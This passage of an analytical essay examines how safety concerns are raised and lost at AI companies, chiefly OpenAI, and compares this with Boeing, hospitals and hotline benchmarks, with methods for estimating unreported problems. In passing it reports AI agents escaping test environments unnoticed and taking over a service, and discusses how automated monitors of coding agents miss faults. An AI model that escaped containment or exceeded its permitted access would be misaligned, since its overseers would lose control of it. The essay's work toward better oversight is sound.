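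Wang said she was told she was dismissed for opening an executive's e-mail. She said she had access to the inbox for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove that access, without success. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers also wrote that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and that board members and senior executives knew about the researchers' contacts with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

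Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. Two of the three had just investigated the company's most embarrassing incident, which looks bad. But people who do such work handle more sensitive information than most, so they have more chances to break a rule about it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general had the same difficulty judging claims of reprisal at the agency.

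In their letter, the three warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was making former colleagues "afraid to speak". The claim comes from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured the effect. It is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive was, because colleagues react to what they think happened. If they do not know which conduct led to a dismissal, they may avoid everything that resembles it.

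Under the reporting rule, a small increase in perceived risk might be enough to keep the engineer quiet. With the two-hour form, she expected a gain worth 10 hours, against 2 hours of effort and expected personal harm equivalent to 4 hours. Suppose the dismissals convince her that reporting carries an extra 3% chance of a setback she would give up 150 hours to avoid. The expected harm rises by 4.5 hours, which brings the total of effort and harm to 10.5 hours, more than the gain, so she doesn't report. In that case, OpenAI would have undone the benefit of its shorter form even if every dismissal was justified.

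A company in this position could let someone independent read the evidence and say publicly whether a safety concern played any part, without publishing anybody's file. It could also tell staff exactly what they may discuss with an outside evaluator, since Korbak and his employer evidently disagreed about that.

### People who left and people who spoke to reporters

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, left the company after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that its culture was "broken". He thinks OpenAI still fixes problems as they appear, which worked for chatbots, but that agents need the layers of protection found at airports and nuclear power stations. In the interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (WBOI, 2026), he described safeguards that still work after a tired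 mechanic ticks the wrong box. OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson said that he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but that the speed of work made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He was complaining more about futility than fear. He objected to the whole way the company launches models, so it is also hard to imagine which form he could have filled in. Reviewers cannot resolve a complaint about culture by repeating a test, as they can with a complaint about a sandbox.

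In November, more than two dozen sources described similar worries to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees of leading AI companies felt that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

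The sources described open debate inside both companies, which is some evidence against a severe chilling effect. But the sources spoke to a reporter anonymously, which may mean that they had tried the internal route and given up, or that they did not trust it. Mills's article is about the fears themselves, so it does not show which channels the employees had used or how many of their colleagues disagreed.

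### When a concern changed a decision

According to the Times, OpenAI announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Inc. Russia later described this as a delay while developers brought the model up to the company's safety standards. Either way, staff concerns affected a launch worth a great deal of money.

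The timing probably helped the researchers. The Hugging Face attack had drawn in state attorneys general, and OpenAI had just paused the training of its most advanced models, so an executive who ignored them would have been taking an obvious risk. The two employees who e-mailed months earlier had only a prediction to offer. In the rule's terms, *p* was much higher in September, though the channel may have been no easier to use.

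The repair on 5 July is less clearly a success. Responders reported that agents had taken over a service, and OpenAI shut it down the same day. The responders had hard evidence, and the service had already failed, so nobody had to give up anything to agree with them. It is harder to get a company to act on concerns about missing safeguards, because the company would certainly have to give something up to prevent harm that has not happened yet.

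In July, after the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies jointly called for slower development in an open letter, according to KJZZ. Each signer was less likely to stand out among so many names, much as in an information escrow. By September, some of the companies' executives were also calling for a slower pace. The letter may have influenced them, but so may the attack and the public alarm that followed.

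Much less is known about other companies. The Times reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments without the companies knowing at the time. The record of who warned whom at OpenAI is unusually detailed, partly because the company published a long report and partly because many of its staff have talked to journalists. This does not mean OpenAI is the worst; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, thinks it had especially bad security but that other AI companies were not much better.

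News coverage also favours certain kinds of failure. It misses the leaking connection that a manager closes, and nobody hears about the log line that an engineer decides is not worth eight hours of writing. The only sign that AI companies lose concerns this early is that many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's internal reporting system.

The table places each case at the step where it seems to have stopped. Most stopped late, often with people who had the power to act, and easier reporting forms would not have helped in those cases. Lost concerns rarely become public, so the table can't show how many stop earlier.

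| Step that failed | Case | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI learned of it about a week later | OpenAI's own report |
| Finding a channel | Insiders whom AIWI interviewed | Many did not know or understand the internal system | Interviews, number not stated |
| Unclear, between judging and triage | Team observation, late May 2026 | Response leaders still did not know of the message board on 6 July | OpenAI's own report |
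| Triage | Monitoring alert, 27 June 2026 | On-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's own report |
| Decision, on partial information | Compromised service, 5–6 July 2026 | OpenAI repaired it and restarted its tests | OpenAI's own report |
| Decision | E-mails about monitoring | Executives put the release date first | Messages seen by the Times; two employees |
| Decision | Security warnings since before late 2022 | Leaders and the board heard them; major changes came in 2026 | Anonymous sources; OpenAI says it invests heavily |
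| Decision | Tumbler Ridge account, 2025 | No referral to the police before the attack | Press reports that differ on who decided |
| After reporting: alleged retaliation | Three dismissals, October 2026 | OpenAI cites breaches of information rules; the three dispute this | Public statements by both sides |
| None | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI held back the release | OpenAI's announcement, as the Times reported it |

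## Measuring the concerns that were never raised

A concern that an engineer keeps to herself leaves no record, so a company can only estimate how many it is missing. Most companies look at the number of reports instead. If staff report each problem at most once and raise no false alarms, that number is

reports = problems × share noticed × share reported

The last term is the reporting rate. The table shows three invented companies that each receive 24 reports a year.

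| Company | Problems | Share noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 30% | 20% | 24 |
| B | 100 | 60% | 40% | 24 |
| C | 40 | 75% | 80% | 24 |

Company A has ten times as many problems as company C, and 376 of them never reach the people who handle reports. If company A's count of reports doubled to 48, the cause might be twice as many faults, better monitoring tools or less frightened staff. A count of zero is just as hard to interpret, because the hotline may be out of order, as some of those Soltes tested were.

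### Boeing after the door-plug accident

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737-9 in flight. Boeing already had a confidential and anonymous channel, Speak Up, for safety and quality concerns. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) states that staff sent more than six times as many reports in January and February as in the same months of 2023. SupplyChainBrain's *Number of Boeing Workers Using Service to Report Safety Concerns Skyrockets* (2024) quotes a Boeing executive as saying that those two months had matched the total for all of 2023 "because we're continually encouraging it".

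Reports rose by 220% over the whole of 2024, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Suppose Boeing received 100 reports in 2023, or about 8 a month. It would then have received about 100 in the first two months of 2024 and 220 in the other ten, a fall from 50 a month to 22. Boeing also says that reports nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which would mean up to 33 a month in 2025. Reports therefore fell after the first two months of 2024 but later rose again, so the shock of the accident cannot be the whole explanation.

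Boeing attributes the growth in reports to greater trust in the process. But it also trained nearly 160,000 employees to recognise and report hazards, which may have raised the share of problems they noticed. It redesigned Speak Up so that reporters could follow their case on a private page, and stopped assigning reports to the reporter's direct manager. Either change could have raised the reporting rate. The number of defects may also have changed, and the count alone cannot separate these effects.

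Some of the extra reports may have come from people who would previously have told their manager. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress finished reviewing Boeing's safety culture, after more than 250 interviews. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* describes staff who did not understand which reporting system to use or when, distrusted Speak Up's anonymity, and took most concerns to their managers, who did not consistently enter them in the company's safety system. The panel could not identify a clear and consistent reporting channel.

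The old Speak Up count therefore left out many concerns that staff had raised. The panel recommended that Boeing record and track what employees tell supervisors informally. This is good advice, but a company that follows it will see its total rise even if staff raise no more concerns than before.

Boeing also gave the 2024 increase only as a percentage, as Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* (2025) pointed out. Reports could have risen from 100 to 320 or from 10,000 to 32,000. In a company of 178,000 people, 320 reports would be one for every 556 employees, and 32,000 would be about one for every six.

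### Whether more reports mean fewer lawsuits

If a high number of reports mainly indicated misconduct, companies with more reports should be sued more often. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. They measured how actively each company used its system, partly by the number of reports. An earlier draft, summarised in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), compared this activity with later lawsuits.

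| Difference for one standard deviation more activity | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives 3.8% and 9.1% for the first year, probably from another version of the paper. The effect on lawsuits is small, about two fewer for a company with 50 pending suits. Stubben and Welch also found no sign that active internal systems led to more reports to regulators, which should reassure executives who worry that encouraging complaints will send staff to the authorities.

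The researchers found fewer lawsuits at companies with more hotline reports. This is good evidence against treating a high count as bad news, because companies with more misconduct would tend to have more reports and more lawsuits, which would have hidden any benefit of the hotline.

These findings are weaker evidence that reports prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may promote its hotline and also avoid the behaviour that gets companies sued. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used their systems less, and Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* says the same of companies with weak internal controls or rapid growth. Managers who hear about a complaint early may also settle it before anyone sues, which reduces lawsuits without necessarily reducing harm. A better test would be to promote the hotline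 in randomly chosen divisions and compare them with the rest.

AI companies typically grow quickly, so their staff may use internal reporting systems less than the size of the workforce would suggest. However, the study measured lawsuits, and a fault in a sandbox can be serious without leading to one.

### What hotline benchmarks leave out

Companies that want to know whether their count is normal usually turn to firms that sell hotlines. The largest dataset comes from NAVEX, the vendor that Anthropic uses. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees, up from 1.57 in each of the previous two years. A tenth of organisations received more than 13.6 per 100.

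NAVEX has an interest in these numbers because it sells reporting software and custom benchmarks. Its advice that companies bring all their channels into a single system is reasonable, but NAVEX sells such a system. Its customers have chosen to pay for a reporting system, so they may differ from other companies.

How a company records concerns has a large effect on its reporting rate. Organisations that logged every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, against 1.06 for those that logged only web and telephone reports. An AI company with 5,000 staff would need 118 reports to match the first median and 53 to match the second. If it compared only its web and telephone reports with the 2.36 median, its staff would appear to raise unusually few concerns.

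The benchmark also leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, where staff may be least likely to raise concerns. A company with 300 employees is included only if it has at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees, twice the overall median. The published figures therefore overstate how often staff at small companies report concerns.

Almost half of the reports (48%) concerned workplace conduct, such as incivility or harassment, so an organisation could receive an average number of reports but none about technical concerns. NAVEX found that accounting made up a much larger share of reports at organisations that received very few, and wondered how those organisations were explaining their channel's purpose. An AI company whose reports are all about colleagues' behaviour might ask whether staff know they can report concerns about a model.

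Other common measures are just as hard to interpret. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, says 56% of its cases are anonymous. A high share could mean that frightened people feel able to use the channel, or that staff who once gave their names no longer dare to. NAVEX's median substantiation rate, the share of investigated allegations that a company confirms, was 44%. A company could raise its rate by discouraging staff who lack proof from reporting.

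### Looking for problems independently

A company can find out what its reporting system misses by looking for problems itself and then checking which ones are in the system. The US health department's inspector general has done this with hospitals. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) found that a quarter of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, were harmed during their stays in October 2018. The inspector general's office then traced 299 of these events, among 770 patients, through the hospitals' own records.

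HHS OIG's 2025 study found that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of patient harm events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The office's 2012 study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, had put the share at 86%. But staff may not have become that much more willing to report. At least part of the improvement may come from the 2025 study also counting harm that hospitals detected through other surveillance.

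The inspector general also asked why events were missing. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. For others, they said that recording such events was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) often traces these answers to narrow definitions of harm. A list of examples might recover such concerns, but a shorter form or an anonymous line would not, because the concerns are lost when a person judges whether something is worth reporting.

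According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a September 2025 study found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization. These falls were clearly harmful, so unclear definitions of harm cannot explain every failure to report. However, the figure measures reporting by the homes, and individual nurses may have told their managers about many of the falls.

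Hospitals investigated few of the patient harm events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they also reported few of these events to federal and state authorities. A regulator that judges AI companies by the incidents they disclose may likewise see only a small part of what the companies' staff know.

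An AI company could ask a team from outside the project to read 200 randomly chosen test runs and list the faults. Suppose the team finds 50 and asks the people who worked on those runs which ones they had seen. If they say they saw 20 and reported 8, that would mean they noticed 40% of the faults and reported 40% of those they noticed. But it is easier to say "I didn't see it" than "I saw it and kept quiet". If they had actually seen 30, the reporting rate would be only 27%.

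### Comparing two sources

Reviewers miss faults as well. A company can allow for this by checking how far their list overlaps with what staff reported. Suppose staff report 20 problems, a review finds 60, and 12 appear on both lists. The review found 12 of the 20 problems that staff reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the problems, then its 60 findings imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 20 × 60 / 12 = 100

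Staff therefore reported 20% of all problems. The two lists together contain 68 different problems (20 + 60 − 12), which leaves about 32 that neither source found. A reporting rate should count only the problems staff noticed, because they cannot report the others. If they noticed half of all problems, they reported 40% of those.

The method matches problems rather than people, so it can include anonymous reports. However, someone has to recognise when two descriptions refer to the same fault. If the company overlooks three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. With lists this short, chance also affects the estimate. If the true total is 100, the overlap would usually fall between 8 and 16, which gives estimates from 150 down to 75.

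A more serious error arises when both sources find the same obvious cases. Suppose there are 200 problems, 40 obvious and 160 subtle. Staff report half of the obvious problems and none of the subtle ones. The review finds 60% of the obvious problems and 36 of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Staff report | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Review finds | 24 | 36 | 60 |
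| On both lists | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Estimate | 40 | none possible | 100 |

The totals are the same as before, so the company again estimates that there are 100 problems and that staff reported 20% of them. In fact, staff reported only 10% of the problems that exist. The review found 60% of the problems staff had reported because those were all easy to find, but it found a much smaller share of the rest.

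Separate calculations for the obvious and subtle problems would expose the mistake. The estimate for the obvious ones is correct (20 × 24 / 12 = 40). The company cannot estimate a total for the subtle ones because the overlap is zero, but it learns that staff reported none of the 36 the review found. A company should therefore sort problems by how easy they are to see before comparing the lists.

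The estimate can also be too high. This happens when reviewers concentrate on systems that nobody has reported, or when staff skip faults that they expect the review to catch, because the overlap between staff reports and review findings is then too small. Choosing the sample at random avoids the first problem, and keeping its contents secret until afterwards helps with the second.

In March 2026 OpenAI said its automated monitoring of internal coding agents had flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with other behaviour. This helps show how well the monitor catches what staff report. To calculate a reporting rate, outsiders would also need to know how many real problems the monitor found and how many of those an employee had noticed. If staff reported 20 problems and the monitor found those and 40 more, staff reported a third of the known total. If it found 1,980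 more, they reported 1%. OpenAI's claim would be true in both cases. The claim also doesn't show that the monitor catches everything, since employees may report mainly the obvious cases, which are also the easiest for software to detect.

### Asking staff what they did not report

Only staff can say which concerns they noticed but did not raise. Boeing already surveys employees whom the Federal Aviation Administration authorises to carry out certain checks on its behalf. An outside company asks them whether they have perceived interference with that work in the past 12 months. According to Boeing, 8.9% said yes in 2024, down from 12.1% in 2023 and 13.9% in 2022. This trend is easier to interpret than the rise in Speak Up reports, because it does not depend on anyone deciding to file a report. Asking the same people whether they had reported the interference would also give a reporting rate.

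A good question for AI staff might be, "Think of the last safety problem you noticed at work. Did you report it?" This is easier to answer accurately than a question about every problem in the past year. But it counts each person equally, so it gives too little weight to testers who see a new problem every week.

People who were too afraid to report a concern may also be too afraid to admit that in a survey. The company could protect them with the switching method used in the Bangladeshi garment factories, by changing a fifth of the "yes, I reported it" answers to "no". If 52% of the recorded answers are then "no", the share who really kept quiet is (0.52 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 40%, and the reporting rate is 60%.

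Non-response is a bigger problem. About two-thirds of the Boeing employees who received the 2024 survey responded. If two-thirds of an AI company's staff responded to a survey and their reporting rate was 60%, but the rate among the rest was 30%, the true rate would be 50%. AIWI's interviews with self-selected insiders cannot supply the missing responses.

A survey also can't detect a fault that nobody saw, or one that staff saw but did not regard as a problem. A company could find the second kind by showing staff short descriptions of real faults and asking which ones they would report. If most testers say they would not report a sandbox that fetched one outside file, the company has found a gap in its guidance without waiting for an incident.

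### Figures a company could publish

Large companies already publish some totals without naming anyone. Boeing (2026) reports 6,865 contacts with its ethics office in the year to October 2025. Of these, 4,624 were requests for an investigation, and 1,300 of those requests (28%) did not contain enough information to investigate. If an AI company published the same figure, readers could see whether its reviewers often lacked a way to ask reporters for more detail.

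The following figures would tell outsiders more than a single count, and none of them requires a description of an individual case.

| Figure | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff, by channel, including those made to managers | Whether a rise comes from new concerns or a change of channel |
| Numbers of misconduct reports, incidents and AI safety concerns | Whether staff use the channel for technical problems |
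| Share of reports that are anonymous, and share of those reporters who answered questions | Whether anonymous reports are workable |
| Median time to a first reply and to a decision | How long reporters wait |
| Share of launch-related concerns decided before the launch | Whether answers arrive in time to matter |
| Share confirmed, share that led to a change, and appeals that succeeded | What reports achieve, and how often the first review was wrong |
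| Retaliation complaints, and the share confirmed | How risky reporting may be |
| Survey estimate of problems noticed but not reported, with the response rate | The reporting rate |
| Number of problems found by an independent review, and how many staff had already reported | What the channel misses |

The last two rows matter most, because without them nobody can tell whether a company has few reports because it has few problems or because staff aren't reporting them. They are also the hardest to produce, and a company that publishes them honestly may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Common definitions across the industry would make comparisons between companies fairer.

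Publishing the number of reports can also change it. Managers have a reason to discourage reports if executives promise to reduce the number, and can ask their teams to file trivial ones if executives promise to increase it. Estimates from a random review are harder to manipulate, provided the people whose work is under review do not choose the sample.

Small numbers can still identify a reporter, for example if a company says that it received one safety concern about a particular model in March. The company could publish yearly totals instead, and it should merge any category with fewer than, say, five reports into another. If it just left the small category out, but gave a total of 12 and showed the other two categories as 5 and 6, anyone could work out that the third contains one. It should give the full breakdown only to the board or an outside auditor who has promised to keep it confidential.
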